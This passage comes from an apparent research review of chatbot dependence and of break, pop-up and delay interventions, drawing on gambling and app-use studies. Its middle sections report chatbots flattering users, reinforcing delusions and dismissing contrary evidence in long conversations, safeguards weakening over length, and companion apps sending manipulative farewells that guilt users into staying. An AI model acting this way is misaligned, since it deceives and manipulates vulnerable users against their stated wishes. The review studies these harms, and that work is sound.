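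Session length may still be connected with dependence. Milton and colleagues counted only large differences (above 0.7 standard deviations) that survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate one. Participants also estimated their own session lengths, and as described earlier, people absorbed in an activity lose track of time. Dependent users were much more likely to agree that they became "fully absorbed" when using a chatbot, even though their reported session lengths didn't set them apart. This may be because people can become absorbed in short sessions, or because absorbed people misjudge how long their sessions last.

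Feeling dependent on a chatbot is also different from making bad decisions with one. Few of these young adults used chatbots for company. They described asking for help with homework, code, restaurants and messages to friends, and some worried about losing the ability to do these things alone. Someone could ask for such help twenty times a day without ever spending three hours on one painful question. The person deciding whether to leave their partner could spend those three hours once and rarely use a chatbot otherwise. Frequency seems a better guide than conversation length to a growing habit, but neither study measures the quality of a decision made in one night.

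The difference matters when designers choose what triggers a reminder. Someone might open a chatbot twenty times in a day, for three minutes each time, to ask whether something their partner has just said was normal. A reminder triggered by a three-hour session, or even a ten-minute one, would never appear. One based on the daily total of an hour might, and one based on how often the person comes back almost certainly would.

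Heavy users also turn to chatbots for different reasons. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The largest group, 125 entries, described role-play in fictional worlds that users built and came to prefer to daily life. Another 86 described attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In 13 entries, users described what the researchers call an "epistemic rabbit hole", asking one open-ended question after another and finding it hard to stop. The other entries had no clear type. Reddit posts can't show how common each pattern is among users in general. Some researchers also doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is little evidence of lasting harm to daily functioning.

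The person in the running example doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, though going over the same relationship question for three hours is perhaps closest to the rabbit hole. Role-players are particularly hard to limit with timers because some keep several chats going at once, with different versions of the same character, so a limit on each separate chat would do little for them.

Shen and colleagues also looked at how people had tried to cut down. Stopping outright, often by deleting the app or the account, had mixed results, with 13 entries calling it helpful and 15 unhelpful. Replacing the chatbot with something similar, such as writing stories, drawing or a related hobby, seemed to work better for role-players, and 18 of 19 entries called it helpful. Spending more time with other people helped all four of the people attached to a companion who tried it, but none of the three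 role-players who did. These numbers are very small and come from people who chose to post. Still, they suggest that what someone does during a break may matter as much as the break itself, and a lock-out doesn't give people anything else to do.

Heavy use isn't always a problem, and you can't tell whether it is just by measuring time. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of posts that appear to be by teenagers, draws on an approach that separates frequent use from problematic use by its consequences: whether the person has lost control over it, whether it is harming them, and whether it has pushed out things they value, such as sleep or friends.

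### How a chatbot's replies change in a long conversation

A conversation's length also affects the model. A chatbot produces each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies, so something it wrote at ten o'clock can influence what it writes at midnight.

In the example, the person describes a quarrel at a quarter past ten, and the chatbot calls the partner's behaviour "dismissive". The person then uses the word about two other quarrels. By midnight, the person and the chatbot have between them called the partner dismissive a dozen times, and a reply that treated the partner as tired or worried would be inconsistent with two hours of conversation. Models tend to continue in keeping with what came before, so the chatbot is likely to agree with the person, even though nothing new has emerged about the partner. Role-play can build up in a similar way. After two hundred messages in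 the voice of a devoted lover, the model has a strong pattern to follow and few examples of anything else.

The effect may appear before a conversation gets very long. In experiments cited by Moore and colleagues, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to a moral dilemma differed substantially before and after ten rounds of discussion. Ten rounds is about twenty messages, not many more than the median conversation in the logs has.

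Several of the 19 logs show how this can affect someone who tries to step back. One participant did what we might hope a person would do during a break and brought the chatbot evidence against its being sentient, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it. Another asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A new chat normally starts without the old text, but this user carried the important part over by hand. A third began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

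Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and others (2026), who conclude that flattering chatbots can cause delusional spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". These are simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If the result holds for real people, it supports the earlier suggestion that flattery can mislead even a rested, alert user.

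OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, said that ChatGPT had assisted in his death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can be "less reliable in long interactions", as some of the model's safety training may weaken. About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

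According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since said that an updated version of GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. On the company's tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% for conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually over a conversation.

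A figure of 95% is a large improvement if earlier versions did much worse, but in a long conversation small failure rates add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of individual replies to sensitive messages are acceptable and that failures are independent of one another. The chance that twenty such replies are all acceptable is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so about 64% of conversations with twenty sensitive messages would contain at least one bad reply. Real failures aren't independent, and OpenAI's tests use unusually difficult cases, so the true figure could be far lower. The arithmetic only shows that long conversations carry more risk even when the model gets no worse as they go on, because they contain more replies.

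It is less clear whether models still get worse. In *DelusionEval*, described earlier, replies worsened when researchers added hundreds of earlier messages, so at least one model still had this weakness in 2026. In Moore and colleagues' logs, GPT-5 still flattered users and encouraged delusions. But of the messages with a known model, 81% came from GPT-4o and only 12% from GPT-5, which was too few for the researchers to compare the two. The logs also predate OpenAI's May 2026 updates.

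The effect of an interruption depends on which of these problems is occurring. If bad replies occur at a steady rate, any limit that shortens conversations reduces how many a person sees. If the old text makes each new reply worse, clearing that text would help more than a pause.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they decide to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when users say goodbye. People often say goodbye before they end a conversation, according to Harvard's abstract of a 2026 talk on this research, and that gives an app one more chance to reply.

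Researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then a script sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers read each reply and looked for emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. They found it in 37.4% of the replies from five apps, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none, which brings the figure for all six down to 31%.

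These tactics are dark patterns, designs that steer people into acting against their own intentions. They appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long conversation or an established relationship. The audit can't show whether the companies planned them or the models had learned to act like clingy partners.

De Freitas and colleagues ran four experiments, with about 3,300 American adults in total, to test whether the tactics work. In the one that tested the effect on behaviour, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, but they could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

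| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Implies the chatbot will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
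| Tries to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

The audit also found a sixth tactic, not tested in the experiment, in which the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. It appeared in 3% of manipulative replies. The tactics' shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", was also one of the mildest. The paper's widely quoted finding that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from this reply and refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98, so users typically stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

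Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied at least once more, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were going. In 42.8% the person was polite, even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab them by the arm. People stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot hinted at something to come, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay measurably longer, apparently because they wanted to object and then leave. The researchers interpret the anger as reactance, resistance to a perceived attempt to limit one's freedom.

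The participants were paid and had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. A user with months of shared history might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore a companion's pleading. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, teenage users described guilt, obligation and grief towards their companions, which gives some reason to expect that leaving would be harder. They had these feelings even though they knew the companions were artificial, so a notice reminding people that they are talking to a machine may do little to make leaving easier.

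Recognising the tactic might do more to help people leave. According to Harvard's announcement of the talk, people who saw a manipulative intent behind the reply were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. In another of the experiments, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

Apps can also discourage people from leaving for good. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI, a popular role-play app, warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". One user thought the company knew its app was addictive and wanted children to reconsider at the last moment.

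A break reminder and a farewell message that urges someone to stay are both design friction, and they can look almost identical. Each puts an extra message or click between people and what they were about to do. A fairly clear difference is that the farewell message comes after someone has said they want to stop, so the app is working against a stated intention. A break reminder interrupts someone who is about to continue, and it is less clear whether this goes against their wishes, because someone who keeps typing at one in the morning may want to do exactly that. China has a rule on easy exit, but most of the debate about long conversations has concerned how to interrupt people rather than how to let them leave.

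The two kinds of friction can also occur together. Suppose the person in the example is using a companion app with a break reminder. The reminder appears at one o'clock, and this time they type that they ought to sleep. The chatbot replies that there is one more thing it has been meaning to say about their partner. The company could count the reminder as seen and acted on, even though the person is still there ten minutes later with the draft message open. The app could avoid this by locking them out, which doesn't depend on their saying goodbye, or by having the chatbot answer "good night".

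## Do forced breaks and messages work in gambling?

Gambling companies already lock people out after long sessions, and researchers have studied the results in tens of thousands of players. Longer breaks keep people away for longer, but most players return soon after the lock lifts. In the largest trial, half of the 15-minute breaks were followed by more betting within seven minutes. Pop-up messages have corrected some mistaken beliefs about gambling but have rarely changed how much people gamble. Nearly all of this research measures bets, money and minutes. These measures make sense for gambling, where each further bet costs the player money on average, but they don't show whether players thought more carefully about their decisions.

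### Two opposite predictions

The usual argument for a forced break is that it helps players think clearly again. In a 2012 review, the psychologist Mark Griffiths recommended that gambling sites impose a break of at least five minutes, and preferably longer, on anyone who had played fast, repetitive games for an hour. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (2021), Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues summarise the reasons for such breaks. Gamblers find it hard to keep to limits they set themselves, and a pause gives them time to think more rationally. It may also end dissociation, in which they lose track of time, themselves and their surroundings.

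Harris and Griffiths describe a theory that predicts the reverse, the psychiatrist Nathaniel McConaghy's behaviour completion model. It holds that people who repeat a driven behaviour often enough form a model of it in the brain, and a cue, such as the sound of a slot machine, activates it. If something then stops them before they finish, they feel tense and crave the activity until they complete it. A break would therefore make players keener to go on, at least at first. Someone locked out of a chatbot just after asking whether their partner still loves them might react similarly.

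### Craving after a short break

Blaszczynski and colleagues tested these predictions in 2015 with 141 university students, who played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break, and measured their craving with a questionnaire. Students craved the game more after a three-minute break than after no break, and most after an eight-minute break. The breaks seemed to increase craving by making students tense or irritable. They did not reduce dissociation.

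The result fits the behaviour completion model, but the experiment was a poor test of the rival theory. The students were not regular gamblers and had no money at stake. Critics quoted by Hopfgartner and colleagues also doubt that 15 minutes of simulated play could cause dissociation. If it didn't, there was no dissociation for the break to end. Craving is also a feeling, so a student who reported more of it might still have been willing to stop playing.

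In the virtual casino experiment described earlier, the pop-up reminding students of their spending limit stopped the game without increasing craving. Of the students who saw it, 90% kept to their limit, compared with 43% of the others. The pop-up gave students a reason to stop that they had chosen themselves, whereas the blackjack players just had to wait.

A much longer break may reduce craving. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, describe a randomised trial in which at-risk gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for seven days and could not shorten the exclusion. It reduced their craving and their distorted beliefs about gambling, but did not change their gambling habits in the short term. Craving may therefore rise over minutes and fall over days, although the two experiments involved different people and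 different games. The exclusion is also the clearest sign in these studies that time away can improve how people think, but it lasted nearly 700 times as long as a fifteen-minute break.

In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke, Dickinson and colleagues (2019) measured behaviour rather than craving. They gave 74 experienced gamblers £40 each to bet on a card game at 50p a time, and let them keep whatever was left. After 100 bets, one group saw the word "Freeze" and could not play for three minutes. Another group spent the three minutes on a different game, in which they had to press a red die as fast as possible unless a bell rang. A third group had no break. From then on, everyone lost every bet, so the researchers could see how long each person kept betting.

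Both breaks slowed people's betting, and the game with the bell slowed it more, but neither clearly led people to stop sooner. Players went on to make an average of 17.3 bets after the plain break, 21.5 after the game with the bell and 21.7 without a break. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Players may have slowed down too little to think much about their next bet. Before the break, they waited an average of only 0.23 seconds between seeing a result and betting again, so even a pause two or three times as long would have left no time to reconsider. The experiment also excluded anyone who reported gambling problems, and most participants stopped before losing half their money, so they had little to gain from a break.

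### The problem with comparing interrupted and shorter sessions

Studies of real gamblers avoid the artificial setting but can lack a suitable comparison group. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the play of 7,190 people on video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines, run by Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping. After an hour of play, the terminals locked players out for 90 seconds. Because this happened to everybody, the researchers had no uninterrupted sessions of more than an hour for comparison, so they matched the interrupted sessions with similar ones that had ended just short of an hour.

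They found no significant difference in how much players staked in their next session or how long it lasted. Players who had been through a forced break did spend more over the next 24 hours, probably, the researchers thought, because heavier gamblers trigger more breaks. (Hopfgartner and colleagues later described the same study less favourably, as showing higher stakes and longer sessions after the break.)

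This comparison is misleading because someone who leaves after 58 minutes has decided to stop, while someone who reaches the hour is still playing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people who leave by choice are gambling again an hour later, and that among 100 people who reach the hour, 70 would still be gambling an hour later without a break and 50 with one. The break helps, but comparing 50 with 20 makes it look harmful. Matching people on how much they have bet and won doesn't solve this, because they still differ in whether they wanted to continue. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it compared conversations that reached a three-hour reminder with conversations that ended ten minutes earlier.

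### The randomised trial in Norway

Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who gets which break. In April and May 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly divided 21,129 of Norsk Tipping's online players into eight groups. About 60% of the players kept the company's existing break of 90 seconds after an hour of play. For the other seven groups, the pop-up announcing the break had a logout button. Three of these groups had breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes and 15 minutes respectively. Another three had the same breaks plus a note of how much the player had bet, won and lost that day. The last group had a 90-second break with the note but no countdown, so players could not see how long they had to wait.

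The researchers recorded 156,989 breaks and measured how long players waited to bet again once each one had ended.

| Break | Median wait after the break | A quarter of waits lasted at least | Break plus median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 min | 2.2 min | 2.0 min |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 min | 3.0 min | 2.1 min |
| 90 seconds, with note but no countdown | 1.0 min | 4.0 min | 2.5 min |
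| 5 minutes | 1.6 min | 9.1 min | 6.6 min |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 min | 39.9 min | 21.5 min |

Longer breaks kept people away for longer. In a statistical model that allowed for the other features, a 15-minute break increased the wait afterwards by 809% compared with a 90-second one. The change is less dramatic in minutes, since half the players given a 15-minute break returned within 21.5 minutes of being stopped, or 6.5 minutes after the break ended. More promisingly, a quarter of the 15-minute breaks led to at least 40 more minutes away.

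Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that players may have stayed away longer because the break ended a state of dissociation. But they may only have gone to do something else. A player facing a 90-second countdown will probably watch it, while a player facing fifteen minutes may put the phone down and not notice when the lock lifts. The results for the group without a countdown support this explanation. Their break was no longer than the shortest one, but they took about two-thirds longer to return, at least partly because they didn't know when they could.

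The note about the day's bets and losses did not reliably change how long people stayed away. In all eight groups, players typically bet about 20% less in the hour after they resumed than in the hour before the break. This is probably because the hour that triggers a break tends to have unusually heavy betting, so the next one is likely to be lighter whatever happens in between. Longer breaks did not reduce betting further, but they did not increase it either, which counts against the idea that frustrated players come back and bet harder.

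The trial has two limits. Every group had some kind of break, so the trial shows what longer breaks add but not whether a 90-second break is better than none. The results are also per break, not per person, which gives heavy players more weight. A quarter of the players had only one break, and one had 306.

In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) followed players from a month before the trial until more than two months after it. They classed players as "hurried" or "unhurried" by how quickly they had resumed after breaks before the trial. The 15-minute break increased the wait by 1,863% for hurried players and 966% for unhurried ones, and the researchers concluded that it worked better for the hurried group. But hurried players had typically waited only about ten seconds before, compared with 84 seconds for unhurried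 players. The percentages therefore imply new waits of a little over three minutes and about fifteen minutes, so unhurried players gained more time away.

Players who used the logout button stayed away longest, and more players used it when the break was longer. People who log out have presumably already decided to stop, so this doesn't show that the button changed anyone's mind. The original trial gives better evidence because it assigned the button at random. Adding one to the 90-second break increased the wait before playing again by about 24%, which was a matter of seconds for most people. The effect is small, but a button is easy to add and doesn't keep anyone from playing. A chatbot's break notice could include one too, which would at least let people who want to leave do so without saying goodbye to a companion.

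When the trial ended, everyone went back to 90-second breaks and most of the effect disappeared, so most players had not learned to take breaks on their own. Only players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks still took clearly longer to return, by 60% to 66%. The longer breaks had not driven players away, since about 97% of every group kept gambling with the company.

### An hour's break after ten deposits

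A British study reported much larger effects. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined a rule that the online gambling company Skillonnet introduced in August 2021. Anyone who paid money into their account ten times in one day could not deposit or play for the next hour. The study compared the 27 days before the rule with the 27 days after. Across both periods, 2,021 players reached ten deposits in a day a total of 2,994 times.

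Players made an eleventh deposit that day in 73% of cases before the rule and 32% after it. The share who placed another bet that day fell from 99.9% to 55%. Auer and Griffiths conclude that the break still affects gambling after the hour is over.

Much of this drop could come from the counting method. Before the rule, nearly everyone bet again after a deposit because they had just paid in money to bet with. Suppose 100 people make their tenth deposit at eight in the evening, and 45 of them would normally finish by nine. Without the rule, all 100 place another bet. With it, nobody can bet until nine, when those 45 would already have stopped. If they do something else that evening, the share who bet again falls to 55% without anyone having reconsidered. These numbers are invented to match the published result, and some players may have changed their minds. But the comparison can't show how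 many, because the outcome includes the hour when nobody could bet.

Counting by calendar day adds to the problem. A player who makes a tenth deposit at half past eleven at night cannot bet again until half past midnight, the next day, so they automatically count as having stopped. A fairer comparison would ignore the first hour after the tenth deposit in both periods, then count bets over the same number of hours.

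Some players seem to have only postponed their gambling until the next day. The share who placed a bet the next day rose from 66% before the rule to 71% after it, while the share who deposited money barely changed (58% and 59%). This is probably because the break started straight after a deposit, so people left with money in their accounts and came back to spend it. Among players who had reached ten deposits at the start of each period, Auer and Griffiths found no difference in deposits, bets or session length about three weeks later.

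The study offers little support for the craving theory. After the break, 36% of the players who had lost most deposited again the same day, compared with 39% of those who were ahead, and the difference was not statistically significant. The break also doesn't appear to have driven players away from the company. In the period before the rule, 41.2% of players who reached ten deposits in the first week were still betting in the last week, compared with 48.9% in the period after it. The paper's discussion swaps these two figures and wrongly concludes that the break made players less loyal.

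Even a delay can be useful, because players can't lose any more money on the site during the hour.

### Messages that inform and messages that ask

A message that interrupts gambling gives people something to think about, and the interruption helps get their attention. Harris and Griffiths describe an experiment with 92 students, of whom 83% could recall a message that popped up and stopped the game, but only 16% could recall one that stayed on the screen without interrupting play.

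Gamblers report that the wording of messages matters too. Monaghan and Blaszczynski compared messages giving information about gambling with questions prompting players to assess their own play, such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" They tested the messages on 127 regular gamblers in a laboratory and 124 in a more natural setting. Players reported that the questions affected their thoughts and behaviour more than the information did.

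The effects are weaker when researchers measure behaviour directly. Harris and Parke used a message to interrupt 30 gamblers during a coin-tossing game and ask whether they were in control of their risk-taking. Only people who were losing then bet more slowly, and the average stake kept rising whether they were winning or losing.

In a small experiment, Cloutier and colleagues chose 40 students who strongly overestimated their control over gambling and had them play video lottery terminals in a simulated bar. Messages that corrected the students' mistaken ideas reduced those ideas more than pauses did, but neither changed how they gambled. For people who have come to believe something false during a long conversation with a chatbot, time away may likewise do less than a specific reason to doubt it.

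Online casinos have tested pop-ups on a much larger scale. One operator began showing players a message after 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour, asking whether they wanted to continue. Before the message was introduced, only 5 of 4,220 sessions that reached 1,000 games stopped there. Afterwards about nine times as many did, but that was still only around 1% of sessions. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (2015) examined a revised message that told players how they compared with others and invited them to reflect on their own play. The revised message more than doubled the effect, but still fewer than 2% of players stopped.

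Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from results like these. In 2021, McAuliffe and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of safer gambling products and judged self-assessment messages and breaks between rounds to be among the measures with the best evidence. Harris and Griffiths were more cautious and warned that breaks without a message could increase craving. The reviewers disagree partly about what counts as success, since a message can lead nine times as many people to stop while 99% of players still continue.

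The newest results are mostly disappointing, including those of a large randomised trial. The trial, described in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026), involved 18,981 new customers of Norsk Tipping. On their third day of play, most of them received a pop-up with either a 49-second video or a three-question quiz about common mistaken beliefs about gambling. One quiz question was whether several losses in a row make a win more likely. Some customers could skip the pop-up, some had to complete it before playing, and others saw it when they closed their first game and tried to open another.

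Only 7% of people watched the whole video when they could skip it, compared with 98% when they had to watch it before playing. When it came between games, 70% finished the video and 83% finished the quiz. But in the twelve weeks after the pop-up, none of the groups gambled reliably less than customers who had received nothing, and none made more use of tools such as spending limits.

Jonsson, Lakew and Linder (2025), in *Inviting online gamblers to do a self-test*, found that inviting customers to take a test about their own gambling did not change their gambling either. Messages sent directly to customers produced 75% of the completed tests, while a page about responsible gambling produced 1.6%.

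These were mostly ordinary or new customers, many of whom may have had no problem to correct. A message might do more for someone in difficulty while they are losing. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* (2025) describes a planned randomised trial of how prevention messages on gambling machines in Quebec affect players' thinking and behaviour. The comparison group will also face some interruption, because machines in Quebec already make players choose a new time limit or cash out when the old one expires.

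A phone call has worked better than any of these pop-ups. Norsk Tipping contacts customers who gamble heavily and encourages them to think about their habits. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised study of this approach, with 1,003 matched customers in each group. Over the following year, expected losses fell by 30% among customers who received a call, 13% among those who received a letter and 7% among those who received neither. Expected loss is the total amount bet multiplied by the casino's advantage, so luck doesn't affect it. The published graph covers only the 596 customers per group whom the company had handled as planned.

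Unlike a pop-up, the call came from a person, was about the customer's own gambling, and did not interrupt a game, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered. For the person deciding whether to leave their partner, the nearest equivalent would be a friend calling the next afternoon to ask how they are.

### Slower games

Slowing a game down leaves players free to continue but gives them fewer chances to bet. Parke and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people found faster slot machines more exciting, gambled for longer on them, spent more and were slower to give up when they kept losing. In a 2014 study, Corr and Thompson found that a five-second delay after each bet made people give up sooner when they were losing. They concluded that the delay had shifted players' attention from the urge to bet towards their results.

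A delay between bets would save players money even if it left them just as absorbed and badly informed, because they would place fewer bets an hour. In the card game that Parke and colleagues used, a bet lasted 2.5 seconds and players waited another 0.23 seconds before the next, or about 1,320 bets an hour. With five more seconds between bets, the figure would be about 470. If the game paid back 92% of the money staked, as Quebec's machines must by law, someone betting 50p a time would lose about £53 an hour at full speed and £19 with the delay.

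Parke and colleagues also found that players voluntarily paused for longer after a win (0.37 seconds on average) than after a loss (0.21 seconds), so they played fastest when they had the most reason to stop. The researchers suggest adding a delay only after losses. A chatbot could apply the same idea by slowing down only when a conversation is going badly, but it would first have to recognise when that is happening.

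There is little evidence on the speed of play. Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies from 2015 to mid-2022. Nine were about pop-ups, four were about forced breaks and only one was about speed.

### From bets to conversations

People wait out short breaks, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to chatbots. Someone who is upset about their partner at one in the morning has at least as much reason to wait out a 90-second countdown as someone playing a slot machine. They may also find it easier to get around a lock-out, because they can paste their story into another chatbot, whereas Norsk Tipping had about 78% of Norway's regulated gambling market at the time of Arshad and colleagues' trial.

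Gambling researchers can treat less play as an improvement because each bet loses money on average. Another message to a chatbot has no such predictable effect. It might reinforce a false belief, or the person might use it to admit that they started the last quarrel. Time to return, the main outcome in the Norwegian trial, would not show whether a break had helped a chatbot user, because someone who comes back after seven minutes may have thought of a better question. The conversation may also be doing the person good, for example if they have nobody else to talk to that night.

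A conversation also lacks a natural unit like a spin or a hand of cards. The casino that showed its message after 1,000 games chose that number partly because it could count games more easily than it could measure time. Games are also much alike, while a message to a chatbot can be anything from "ok" to an account of ten years of marriage. Unlike a pause between spins, a pause between messages can cut off a thought. If the behaviour completion model is right, the urge to return should be strongest when a lock-out begins before the chatbot has answered a question. Waiting until it has replied might reduce that urge, though none of the gambling studies tested anything similar.

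The British rule's number, ten payments into a gambling account in a day, was itself a warning sign because few people plan to make that many. The closest match in a long conversation might be asking the same question ten times in slightly different words, but repeated questions are much harder to count than payments.

Another difference is that a lock-out on a gambling site blocks the harmful act itself, because the player can't place the next bet there, even if they spend all fifteen minutes wanting to. A chatbot lock-out stops the person from discussing the message to their partner, but they can still send it from their phone.

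## What do delays, time limits and waiting periods do outside gambling?

Apps that add a short pause before social media opens make people open it less often, mainly by giving them a button to turn back. Time limits range from almost useless to very effective, and much of the benefit disappears once the limits end. Whether a pause improves a decision is less clear. Delaying an angry choice has made people more forgiving in some experiments, made no difference in others, and in one made them punish each other more. Pauses can also backfire, because people tend to return to things they haven't finished and may hurry when they know a stop is coming.

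### A pause before an app opens

One sec is a phone app that interrupts users when they open apps they have chosen, such as Instagram. It shows a short animation, by default a six-second breathing exercise, then lets them continue or turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 people who used it for six weeks. On average, they turned back 36% of the time, and over time they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57%. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people regret, cites this figure as evidence that even simple friction works.

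The study compared users with themselves in their first week, not with people who didn't have the app. Anyone who installs one sec has just decided to cut down, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

The one sec app combines a delay, a message inviting people to think, and the option to turn back. To separate their effects, Grüning and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 500 people could watch clips from social media. The option to turn back reduced viewing most, and the delay also reduced it, but the message didn't. The Norwegian gambling trial had a similar result. Adding a logout button to a break kept players away a little longer, but a note about their losses did not.

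This is discouraging for reflective prompts, though a general message before a video clip is very different from a question about someone's marriage. It also suggests that people can turn back without reflecting much. At one in the morning, a "save and close" button might be more useful to the person in the running example than advice to think things over, though it would only help them leave, not decide.

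In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed the records of 1,039 people who had used one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. But people turned back less often as time went on, and over the whole period they continued to the app in two-thirds of cases.

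The second trend has two possible explanations, and each is probably true of some users. One sec may have removed most of the absent-minded openings, leaving those with a purpose, as several users said it had for them. Or people may have stopped noticing the pause. One user wrote that after a couple of months the wait was no longer an inconvenience and didn't stop them as much as it had at the start.

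About 27% of users stopped using one sec for two days or more at least once, most often starting on a Friday. When they came back, they tried to open their chosen apps often at first, then less often within hours, so the effect seems to depend on the friction staying in place. Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside one sec, so people who had already given up on it wouldn't have seen the invitation. They also measured how often people opened their chosen apps, not how long they spent in those or other apps, so it's unclear whether people moved elsewhere.

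A delay before a chatbot opens does little about a long conversation. Someone who opens the chatbot at ten and stays until one encounters the delay only once, before anything has gone wrong. It would suit someone who opens the chatbot for a few minutes twenty times a day.

### What happens when the tool is removed

One sec is one of many digital self-control tools, which track, limit or block the use of phones and computers. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2020) combined the results of seven studies with 15 to 61 participants each. While people had the tool, they spent 0.47 standard deviations less time on the device, site or app it targeted (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.68). If daily use of an app has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, that is about 28 minutes less a day.

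All seven estimates compare people before and during use of the tool, without a control group. When a study tested several versions, the analysis used the most successful one. Both choices probably make the tools look more effective. On the other hand, Monge Roffarello and De Russis left out two studies with unusually large effects.

The seven studies lasted about three weeks on average. Few researchers in the field have kept measuring use after removing the tool, but in two studies where they did, time spent rose almost to its old level. Perceived self-control seemed to last longer than the reduction in use. So people may still feel in control after their old habits return, much as the students in the hypnosis experiment could feel alert while still responding to suggestions. In a 2023 summary, Monge Roffarello writes that the tools are not effective in the long term because they don't help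 people form new habits. The evidence for this is thin, and the paper calls that part of its analysis preliminary.

Nothing newer contradicts it, though. Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, reviewed 70 measures meant to help people aged 10 to 24. Few studies followed people for more than six months, and those that did often found that the effects had weakened. Many of the most widely used tools had not been independently evaluated. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a small trial of settings built into iPhones, people began returning to their old pattern of use after a few days.

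The studies in the meta-analysis are also poor at detecting substitution. Most tools monitor only the device they run on, so if someone moves an hour of use from a phone to a laptop, it counts as a reduction in use.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok gives users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. When they reach it, they must enter a passcode to continue, which according to KEYT requires an active decision.

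Its effect became public in October 2024, when reporters obtained internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. In the company's own test, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

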